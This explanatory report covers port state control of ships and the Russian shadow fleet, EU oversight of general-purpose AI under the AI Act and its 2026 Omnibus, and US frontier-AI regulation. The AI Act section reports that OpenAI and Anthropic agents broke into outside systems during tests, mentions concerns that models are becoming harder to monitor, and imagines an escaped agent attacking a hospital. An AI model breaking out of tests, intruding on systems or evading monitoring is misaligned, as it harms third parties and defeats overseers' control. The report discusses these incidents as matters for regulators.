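Panama and Sierra Leone have almost the same detention rate, but Panama has had many more inspections, so it is safer to conclude that its true rate is below 7 percent. Panama and Liberia run two of the largest open registries, so a flag of convenience isn't necessarily a bad flag. A good ranking also saves owners time, because only ships from white-listed flags can qualify as low-risk. Registries therefore now compete partly on quality, although a few still take the ships that others don't want.

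### Do inspections improve ships?

*On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) uses 4,080 records from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. It identifies 874 cases in which inspectors examined the same ship again, and estimates that ships had 63 percent fewer defects at the next inspection.

That is a large improvement, but inspection may not have caused all of it. The study had no comparable group of uninspected ships. A ship with an unusually bad result would tend to do better the next time anyway, and the worst ships may never have returned to Sweden. Defects are also only a proxy for the accidents that inspections are supposed to prevent.

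The same three researchers studied 42,071 inspections around the Indian Ocean in *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (2010). More than 70 percent of gas carriers with defects had fewer at the next inspection, compared with about 55 percent of general cargo ships. But many problems came back, and a defect in fire protection or other safety equipment at one inspection raised the probability of another such defect at the next by about 17 percentage points. Paperwork problems were less persistent, probably because they are cheaper to fix than rusty steel.

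Mejia and colleagues believed that port inspections had contributed greatly to the fall in accidents, but they said this is hard to prove because accident records are poor, accidents are difficult to connect to earlier inspections, and nobody can observe the accidents that repairs prevented.

European detention figures give mixed evidence about whether ships have improved. Between 2008 and 2017, as ports concentrated on risky ships, yearly inspections fell from roughly 24,000 to 18,000 and detentions from about 1,200 to 700, according to the trade magazine SWZ Maritime. Better targeting by itself should have raised the share of inspections ending in detention, so the fall in that share suggests that ships improved. However, the share has since risen, from about 3 percent in 2019 to 4.18 percent in 2025, and the Paris MoU found no particular type of defect that explained the increase.

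### The Erika and the surveyors' customers

On 12 December 1999 the Erika, a 24-year-old tanker registered in Malta, broke in two in a storm off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian classification society RINA had taken over the ship's surveys from another society in 1998 and renewed its class certificate. In November 1999 a RINA surveyor noticed corrosion but left a closer examination until January.

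A French court convicted the ship's owner, its manager, RINA and the oil company Total, which had hired the ship. The court found that RINA had renewed the certificate hastily and under commercial pressure. RINA argued that it shared Malta's state immunity because it had issued some certificates on Malta's behalf. The courts held that RINA had given up any immunity by taking part in the case, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

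RINA faced ordinary commercial pressures. The owner was paying for the survey, every extra day in a shipyard cost the owner money, and other societies would gladly have taken the business. These pressures could influence a survey even if no one bribed the surveyor. Port inspectors and Total's own staff had also checked the Erika without keeping it in port, but such visits are short and rarely include the insides of ballast tanks, where serious corrosion can go unseen.

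Societies compete for owners, but they also need governments and insurers to trust their certificates, so they have a reason to be strict. The large ones have good records. In 2025 inspectors detained a ship for a defect they attributed to the Norwegian-based society DNV in 8 of 6,078 inspections. The figure was 11 of 95 for a group of societies too small for the Paris MoU to list separately. RINA is now in the highest performance category.

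*Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2009) finds that a ship's age accounts for 40 percent of the factors' combined contribution to detention, and its classification society for 31 percent. The society's share may partly reflect owners of bad ships choosing lenient societies, but a port inspector can use the information either way.

After the Erika, the European Union tightened its control of the classification societies. It also required that when a ship moves from one society to another, the old society tell the new one about overdue surveys and repairs. This rule addresses the same problem as the guidance on banks that switch supervisors, because it stops shipowners from leaving a ship's record behind when they change societies.

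### A rule about oil and a rule about tanks

Surveyors do better when a rule requires little judgment. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compares two rules against deliberate oil discharges by tankers. Tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater to stay stable on the return voyage, then pump the oily water overboard.

A tanker could make these discharges only if it was far from shore, released no more than 60 litres of oil per nautical mile, and kept its total below a fifteen-thousandth of its cargo capacity. A ship that could carry 150,000 tonnes could therefore release up to 10 tonnes per voyage. Crews widely ignored the limits. An aircraft might spot a slick, but it was hard to prove which ship had left it or how much oil it contained. Prosecution also usually depended on the flag state.

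The other rule required large new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it never touched the oil, and later also systems for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Most shipping states had objected to the expense, but by the early 1990s more than nine in ten tankers had the equipment the rule required for their age.

An owner who wanted a tanker without separate ballast tanks would have needed a shipyard to build it, a classification society to approve it and an insurer to cover it. Inspectors could then have detained the ship in any port. But a crew could break the discharge limit without outside help, at night, when it was unlikely to be seen. Mitchell argued in another article from the same year that the successful rules worked by preventing most violations instead of relying on punishment afterwards.

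The comparison is unusually good because the two rules covered the same countries in the same period, and owners could save money by breaking either. But the rules differed in more than visibility. An owner decides on a tank once, when ordering the ship, while a crew has to obey a discharge limit on every voyage. Having the equipment also doesn't prove that less oil reached the sea. Separate ballast tanks come close to proving it, because their water stays clean without any effort from the crew, but a washing system is useful only if somebody operates it.

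This also helps explain the Erika. A surveyor can hardly overlook a missing ballast tank, and the next surveyor would notice it too. But surveyors have to judge how much rust a 24-year-old hull can tolerate, and pressure from a paying customer has the most effect on judgements of that kind.

### Tankers that don't need the ports

In December 2022 the G7 countries and their partners barred their shipping companies and insurers from helping to transport Russian crude oil sold above a price cap. The measure relied on the fact that ships usually need insurance. Russia and its trading partners responded by assembling a "shadow fleet" of old tankers that had hidden owners and could operate without Western services.

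S&P Global (2025) counted 940 shadow fleet tankers in May 2025, including ships in the Iranian and Venezuelan trades. They made up 17 percent of all oil tankers able to carry at least 27,000 tonnes. Sixty percent were at least 20 years old, and many had no insurance or no flag state administering them, as S&P Global later reported. S&P Global also reported a January 2026 estimate by the shipbroker Bancosta that the shadow fleet made up 15 percent of the world's tankers. The two estimates may use different definitions, so they don't show that the fleet shrank.

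The tanker Midag got past nearly every layer of oversight. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) found that it loaded at a Russian oil terminal in May 2026 under the name Midas and the flag of Panama. The United States sanctioned it that month for carrying Iranian oil. By July it had a new name, and a shipping database reported that it was falsely claiming the flag of landlocked Zimbabwe and listed no liability insurer for it.

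Such changes are common. CREA found that 113 ships under false flags carried Russian oil worth €4.7 billion in the first nine months of 2025. In another 2025 count, CREA identified 85 ships that had changed flag at least twice within six months of being sanctioned.

The Paris MoU warns that ships operating outside legitimate oversight may pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at their ports, so inspectors never board them. The lists of flags also have little effect on the owners of these ships, because a flag's poor record doesn't hurt a tanker that never enters a member's port. In February 2026, 65 percent of shadow tankers flew the flags of Cameroon, Russia or Sierra Leone, according to the Kyiv School of Economics' *Shadow fleet tracker* (2026). Cameroon has the worst record on the Paris MoU's black list.

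Sanctions have made this problem worse in one respect. When a reputable insurer, classification society or registry drops a tanker, the owner is supposed to be unable to trade. If the owner trades anyway, fewer people check the tanker's hull, and coastal states face a higher risk of spills, with less chance that an insurer will pay for the clean-up. This is not a decisive argument against sanctions, whose purpose is to reduce Russia's income rather than to make ships safer.

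### Boarding at sea

Because these tankers avoid their ports, European countries have started boarding them at sea. Article 110 of the law of the sea convention lets a warship's crew board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if they reasonably suspect that it has no nationality. But confirming the suspicion doesn't automatically give a navy the right to keep the ship or its cargo. EU forces boarded the Midag in the Mediterranean on 13 November 2026, confirmed that its flag was false and let it sail on. On 1 December, Spanish commandos did the same near Oman with the Soufia 1, which had no flag and no cargo, according to The Straits Times' *EU naval force boards vessel in Indian Ocean*.

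Governments have sometimes gone further and seized tankers. French forces seized the Grinch in January (gCaptain, 2026), and British marines boarded the Smyrtos in the English Channel in June (The Maritime Executive, *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker*, 2026). A government that holds a tanker needs a legal basis, and has to decide who will pay for the ship's upkeep and what to do with the oil and crew.

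The French foreign minister said there had been 18 inspections at sea in total, according to The National's *Paris summit puts Russian ships on notice of boardings* (2026). Port inspectors in the Paris MoU carry out about 45 inspections on an average day. Boardings at sea therefore can't replace port inspections, although they can deter owners who don't want to lose a ship.

They do seem to have made false flags less attractive in the Russian oil trade. The number of ships using them fell from 138 to 48 in the year to July 2026, according to CREA figures in the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *The results and limits of European states' interventions* (2026). The IMO's worldwide list of falsely flagged ships nevertheless grew from 470 at the end of 2025 to 580 by mid-2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026). Both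 counts can be right because the IMO's list covers far more than Russian oil.

Some tankers have moved to weak but genuine registries, and others to Russia's. The Russian flag's share of the shadow fleet rose from 3 percent in May 2025 to 21 percent in February 2026, according to KSE. *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, points out that sailing under the Russian flag removes the main legal reason for boarding these tankers. Russian warships have also escorted some tankers, so stopping one could lead to a military confrontation.

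By extending this protection, Russia takes on direct responsibility for the tankers. It had kept them under other flags partly to avoid that responsibility, and turned to its own registry as others refused them, according to *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* from RUSI, a British defence institute. If a Russian-flagged tanker caused a spill, the victims would at least have an identifiable government to pursue, though they might have trouble getting it to pay.

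On 4 December 2026, France, Britain and more than 20 partners agreed to board and inspect more ships, share intelligence and press for stronger rules on flag states. Some plan to require shadow fleet tankers crossing their territorial waters to report their insurance, according to gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026). The agreement created no new power to seize ships, and the United States was not on the published list of supporters. EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers* reports that the European Commission has separately proposed sanctions on more than 70 additional tankers and a ban on ships insured in Russia, but all 27 EU members would have to agree.

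CREA recommends a shared EU database of legitimate registries and compulsory proof of registration for ships crossing EU waters. The database is easier to defend because it would let any port or navy check a flag within minutes without new powers over passing ships. Compulsory proof would be more useful if coastal states could turn away a tanker that has none. However, European countries depend on free passage through other countries' waters, and a government elsewhere could use a similar rule to delay their ships.

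## General-purpose AI in the European Union: the Commission and the national authorities

An internet company can influence which country's authority will be its main privacy regulator in the European Union. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a company's lead authority is the regulator of the country where it has its main EU establishment. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok chose Ireland, probably more for its taxes and English-speaking workforce than for its privacy regulator. Ireland's Data Protection Commission therefore became the lead authority for most of the largest platforms in Europe. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead puts the most capable AI models under an office of the European Commission.

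### When other countries overruled Ireland

The lead authority investigates a company and sends a draft decision to the authorities concerned in other countries, which have four weeks to object. If the lead rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where each EU country's authority has a vote. The board needs a two-thirds majority, or a simple majority if it can't reach two-thirds in time. The lead then has a month to adopt a final decision that follows the board's ruling.

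In four well-known cases, this procedure raised the fine considerably:

| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, unclear privacy information (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, personalised advertising (January 2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, personalised advertising (January 2023) | €18–23 million | €180 million |
| Meta, sending Europeans' data to the United States (May 2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

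The Irish drafts proposed fining Meta, which owns all three services, at most €109 million in total. The fines in the final decisions totalled about €1.8 billion. A larger fine doesn't necessarily make a decision better, but the board also changed the substance of the advertising cases. The Irish regulator had accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users entitled it to process their data for personalised advertising, and the board rejected that argument.

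The board could correct Ireland's draft decisions but could not make Ireland produce them sooner. Campaigners filed the advertising complaints on the day the GDPR took effect, and the decisions came more than four and a half years later. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98 percent of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The Irish regulator replied that such counts ignored the many complaints it had settled without a formal decision, and that courts would overturn its fines if it did not give companies a fair hearing. It later pointed out that it had imposed two thirds of Europe's GDPR fines in 2022. This fairly answers the charge of leniency, although much of the money came from cases in which the board had made Ireland toughen its decision.

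Other countries can act alone in an emergency. In July 2023, Norway's authority banned Meta from showing Norwegians certain personalised advertising for three months, and that October the board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area. The board can also order a lead authority to widen an investigation. Ireland challenged that power in court and lost in January 2025.

A regulation adopted in late 2025 addresses the delays. From April 2027, authorities will normally have 15 months to finish a cross-border investigation, with up to 12 more for the most complex ones. The deadlines would have helped with the advertising complaints, but a lead authority can still meet them while investigating too little.

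AI companies have already used the lead-authority system. When Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority, so any EU country's regulator could act against it. The company took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. In February 2024 it made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, and Ireland's regulator became its lead authority.

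### Who oversees what under the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, from AI systems, which are products built around a model. ChatGPT is a system, and the trained network behind it is a model. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

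The EU redrew the line between Brussels and national governments in July 2026, in a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive authority over many systems as well as models:

| What the overseer supervises | Overseer |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office |
| Systems that a company or its corporate group builds on its own model | AI Office, with exceptions |
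| AI that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| Most other systems, and most organisations that use AI | National authorities |
| AI used by EU institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The exceptions keep national authorities in charge where they already have specialised supervisors, for example for medical devices, critical infrastructure, banks and courts.

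Whether the AI Office or a national authority oversees an AI product depends partly on whether the same company owns the product and the model beneath it. If a small firm builds a legal research tool on another company's model, the firm's national authority oversees the tool. If the model's developer then buys the firm, the AI Office takes over, even if the tool stays the same. A developer could in theory choose its overseer by deciding whether to build a product itself or leave it to an independent partner. This gives the developer less scope to avoid a regulator than a bank has when it chooses its charter, because the AI Office still oversees the model.

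Three other bodies have advisory roles. The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states, and the Advisory Forum represents industry and civil society. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, with no more than three from any country, and can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which companies lost control of models, according to the European Commission. None of the three bodies can order the AI Office to act, so the AI Board has much less power over it than the data protection board had over Ireland's regulator.

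Responsibilities also still overlap within the Commission. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, after X's AI tool Grok produced sexually explicit images of people, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office oversees AI built into platforms of that size. But the preamble to the Omnibus allows officials to use information from proceedings under one law in proceedings under the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies from having evidence they supplied for one purpose used against them in a different case, but it also means that two teams in the Commission could each hold only part of the evidence about the same defect.

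### A hiring tool that rejects older applicants

The Commission classifies software that sorts job applications as high-risk. Suppose that in 2028 a Spanish firm sells such a tool, which it has built on an American company's model. A German retailer uses the tool, and it consistently gives low scores to applicants over fifty.

1. **Complaint.** A rejected applicant can complain to the German authority that enforces the AI Act and ask the retailer to explain the tool's role in the decision. Germany's equality body can obtain documents about the tool through the same authority.
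2. **Investigation.** The German authority can demand the Spanish firm's records and test the tool. It doesn't have to wait for Spain, because the Act treats AI systems like other products, and each country polices its own market.
3. **The model.** If the fault seems to come from the model, the German authority can't investigate the American company itself. It can ask the AI Office to obtain the information it needs, and the AI Office has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. The Spanish firm can also complain to the AI Office about its supplier.
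4. **Withdrawal.** The German authority can order the Spanish firm to correct or withdraw the tool. If the firm refuses, Germany can ban the tool from its own market and notify the other countries. They must follow unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months, in which case the Commission decides whether the ban was justified.

The result is a fairly clear division of powers:

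| Where the fault lies | Who can ask and test | Who can fine | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's use of the tool | German authority | German authority | German authority |
| The tool | National authorities | National authorities | National authorities, each in its own market |
| The model | AI Office | Commission | Commission, across the EU |

The German authority can solve the applicant's problem without the Commission by taking the tool off the market. Making the American company repair its model is harder, because the AI Office would have to show that the company had broken its own duties, which concern documentation, copyright and large-scale harm. A company can meet all of these duties and still supply a model that is a poor basis for a hiring tool. The Omnibus helps a little by providing for fines on suppliers that don't give the makers of high-risk systems the information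 and assistance the Act requires.

Data protection law also applies because the tool processes personal data. If the Spanish firm and the retailer each have a privacy regulator and an AI regulator, four national authorities could be involved before the AI Office opens a file.

If the American company builds the hiring tool itself, the AI Office oversees both the model and the tool, while the German authority keeps control only over the retailer. If the German authority suspects the American company of breaking the law, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request, but has four months just to say whether it will act. Norway banned Meta's advertising, but the AI Act gives the German authority no power to ban the tool in the meantime. It could order the retailer to stop using the tool, but employers in other countries might carry on.

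The example is set in 2028 because the high-risk rules won't apply to hiring tools until 2 December 2027. They were due in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because technical standards were late and governments had been slow to set up their authorities. Tools already on the market by the new date are exempt until their makers change the design significantly, unless public authorities use them. A firm with a doubtful hiring tool therefore has a reason to release it in 2027 and leave its design unchanged. Until the high-risk rules apply, the rejected applicant would have to rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law.

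### From information requests to possible investigations

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and have a model restricted or withdrawn. A company that breaks the rules or ignores a request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

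The Omnibus gives the AI Office more powers over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also impose penalties for each day a company refuses to cooperate, up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the same company. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding instead of finding a breach. Such commitments could fix problems quickly, but their value will depend on whether the AI Office checks that the company keeps them.

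The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August, probably on the 24th, the date given by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to the 29th, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on the 26th. The office required more than 30 companies to explain why they had not published summaries of their training data. It separately asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor the use of their models.

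The first serious test concerns events of that summer, when agents from OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and Anthropic's models entered three other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

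The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Four months is a reasonable time for a new office to reach this point, and much faster than Ireland's handling of the advertising complaints. But it is slower than the grounding of the 737 MAX, which took aviation authorities three days, though they faced a simpler decision and had decades of practice.

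The Commission may not have jurisdiction over the incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' tests. But the Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

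The Commission's reading makes more sense as policy. If a model breaks into a real company's systems during a test, the damage comes before release, so an overseer that has to wait for release will be too late to prevent it. Aviation authorities oversee test flights for the same reason. But the exemption is in the text of the law, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide how much it covers.

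### Thirty-eight people and the companies' own evidence

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The safety team is smaller than the 45-person FAA office that oversaw Boeing, but it has to monitor every developer of advanced models.

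The office can hire outside experts to help test models, and under the Omnibus it can recover the cost of cases in which it finds a breach. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter oversight, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That is probably the best use of a small staff, but the FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that the office can set sensible priorities only if it learns about new capabilities from someone other than the developer.

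So far the AI Office has had little independent evidence. In May 2026, before its powers took effect, it could test new models only if companies agreed. OpenAI was offering access to a model at the time and talks with Anthropic were continuing, according to KFGO. Companies must now give access if the AI Office demands it. But in an open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk, three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the strictest obligations still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

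Two existing arrangements could help. PPC Land explains that employees and others who work with AI companies can report violations anonymously through a whistleblower tool, while people who use the general complaint form have to identify themselves. An engineer who knew that a company had misdescribed a model could therefore go straight to the regulator. Boeing's engineers were expected to raise such problems with the company first. The Scientific Panel also includes people who have tested advanced models themselves, such as Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing organisation Apollo Research. Their experience is useful, but some of it comes from tests that the developers arranged, so the panel and the companies could share blind spots.

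Some national authorities barely exist. Governments were supposed to name them by August 2025, and the Omnibus cites the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. National authorities have still had to enforce other parts of the Act since August 2026, including the bans on manipulative systems and the labelling of deepfakes. The day after enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) was still reminding governments to designate their authorities properly and give them enough resources. A company can't legally choose its national authority under the AI Act, but it may face little enforcement in any country without a working authority.

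### Refusing the code, or leaving Europe

Companies can show that they comply with the rules on general-purpose models by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to set out how they will assess dangerous capabilities, bring in outside testers and report serious incidents. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

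Although Meta refused to sign the code, it has to meet the same legal obligations as the signatories and explain its own way of doing so, which may take more work and invite more questions. The code could still weaken oversight if the AI Office judges signatories mainly by whether they follow it, because a company could complete every step and miss a risk that the drafters had not thought of.

A company can avoid the Act more completely by withholding its product from the EU. Under Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so a model kept off that market is largely outside the Act. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU its new models that could interpret images, citing the unpredictability of European regulators. Meta's complaint was mainly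 about data protection, and Apple delayed its AI features in Europe because of competition law, so the AI Act is only one of several reasons a company might withhold a product.

The EU has around 450 million fairly wealthy inhabitants, and few companies will give up that market for good. They could more plausibly threaten to delay releases there. European businesses might then get a new model months after their American competitors, and they would press the Commission to relax the rules. That pressure isn't always bad, since some rules may not justify the burden they impose, but it is strongest for the newest and most capable models, whose risks the AI Office has the least experience with.

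A model that is not offered in the EU can also cause harm there. An agent that breaks out of a test in California can attack a hospital in Lyon even if its developer sells nothing in France. The AI Act gives the Commission leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic because both do business in the EU. The Commission would have very little leverage over a developer that did not, even if that developer's agents caused the same damage. European ports similarly have little leverage over tankers that pass along their coasts without stopping.

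The Omnibus's powers of entry apply only to premises in the EU, while most of the leading developers' researchers and computers are in the United States. The AI Office can demand access to a model from Brussels, but it can't enter a developer's laboratory in San Francisco. The American government may also restrict who gets a model. White reports that a committee of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic on 14 July 2026 about US control over access to frontier models. For Europeans, a US government decision may therefore matter more than the company's willingness to cooperate.

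### Brussels or the national capitals

The practical case for moving power to Brussels is that few people know how to test advanced models. If the EU divided the AI Office's 38 safety specialists among its 27 countries, each would get one or two. A single office can also apply the same standard everywhere, and a company can't avoid it by moving its headquarters to another member state.

Centralisation also removes the worry that a small country will protect the companies it hosts. Ireland collects a large share of its corporate tax from a few American multinationals. Its regulator denied that this affected its decisions, and nobody has shown that it did, but the suspicion damaged trust in the system. No single developer is nearly as important to the EU as these companies are to Ireland.

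However, the Commission has its own conflicts of interest. It promotes the use of AI in Europe as well as regulating it, and the AI Office's lead scientific adviser works on both innovation and adoption and the testing of models. The AI Office's conflict is less extreme than that of Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima, since most of the companies the office regulates are foreign and the Commission has little wish to enrich them. The conflict would be stronger if the next serious incident involved a European developer such as Mistral.

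The Commission also conducts the EU's trade policy, which exposes it to pressure from Washington. In July 2026, when the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission might hesitate to fine OpenAI during a tariff negotiation, or other governments might suspect it of hesitating. The GDPR requires national data protection authorities to be fully independent of their governments, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, whose political leaders can weigh a fine against other interests. Moving enforcement to national authorities wouldn't remove this pressure, and a small country threatened with tariffs on its exports might give in sooner than the Commission would.

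The case for Commission oversight is strong for models, stronger than the case for national oversight, because 27 separate examinations would waste scarce experts and rely mostly on the same documents. It is weaker for systems, because the harm they cause often falls on particular people in particular places, and a national authority may notice it first. The Omnibus moved oversight of many of these systems to the Commission and left national authorities with a right to make requests of it.

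The data protection cases suggest a remedy. Ireland's draft decisions changed because other authorities could take a dispute to a board whose decision bound the lead authority. The EU could similarly let a majority of the AI Board require the AI Office to open an investigation, but not to close one. Governments might misuse this power to harass foreign competitors of their own companies, but the AI Office would still decide what the evidence showed, and the Court of Justice could still review any fine.

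## Frontier AI in the United States: companies, states and the federal government

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day and the companies that develop them. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw an AI model from the EU market, but no American agency has a similar power written for AI. Oversight in the United States therefore consists of the companies' own policies, two state laws, voluntary federal testing, and older laws that officials apply where they can.

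### Who can look and who can refuse

| Overseer | What it may see | Can it stop a release? | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's safety staff | Nearly everything | Yes, if its leaders agree | Leaders can overrule the staff or rewrite the policy |
| Outside evaluators such as METR | What the company shows them | No | They go without access |
| California, under SB 53 | Safety plans, risk summaries, reports of serious incidents | No | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
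| New York, under the RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar documents and reports | No | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models that companies submit | No | No penalty |
| Federal review under the June 2026 order | Models that companies submit, up to a month before release | No | No penalty |

The leading developers publish policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards a model needs before release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state enforce these promises. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk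 assessments with each new model. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state doesn't judge whether a plan is good enough, so a company that follows a modest plan faces less legal risk than one that fails to follow an ambitious plan.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban, and the final law is close to California's.

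California also has an agreement with OpenAI, which needed the approval of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to restructure in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the resulting agreement is binding and requires a committee to review the safety and security of each model. The committee can halt a release, but it is part of OpenAI.

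At the federal level, CAISI, an office in the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a review of the most advanced models for national security risks, lasting up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. A developer has some reason to take part, since officials may know about threats that the company doesn't. But a developer rushing to beat a competitor can decline, even though its model may be the one that most needs review.

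### The fight over preemption

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. It can set a floor, which lets stricter state rules remain in force, or a ceiling, which overrides them. The technology industry has mostly wanted a ceiling but has so far failed to get one.

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order used indirect pressure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws through a task force, and it denied part of a federal broadband fund to any state whose AI laws were "onerous".

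The order criticised one state law by name, a 2024 Colorado act that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. In 2026, before the act took effect, Colorado's legislature replaced it with a narrower law that relies mainly on notices, explanations and an opportunity for human review. Federal pressure may have contributed, but it was not the only cause, because Colorado's governor had asked for changes when he signed the original act.

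Congress returned to the subject in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have let states continue to regulate how people use AI but barred them for three years from regulating how companies build it. In return, large developers would have had to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years.

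In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewritten version that would let more protective state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she had not released the full text by the end of the month and that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

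Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, which makes a federal ceiling less likely but doesn't guarantee a federal floor. A bill that hasn't passed by January has to start again in the new Congress. Trahan would still need Republican votes then, because most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House.

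### One audit rule under a floor and a ceiling

Suppose a federal law requires every large developer to have an outside audit once a year, while one state already requires an audit every six months and another requires one every two years.

| | Strict state | Lenient state |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | Every 6 months | Every 2 years |
| Federal floor | Every 6 months | Every year |
| Federal ceiling | Every year | Every year |

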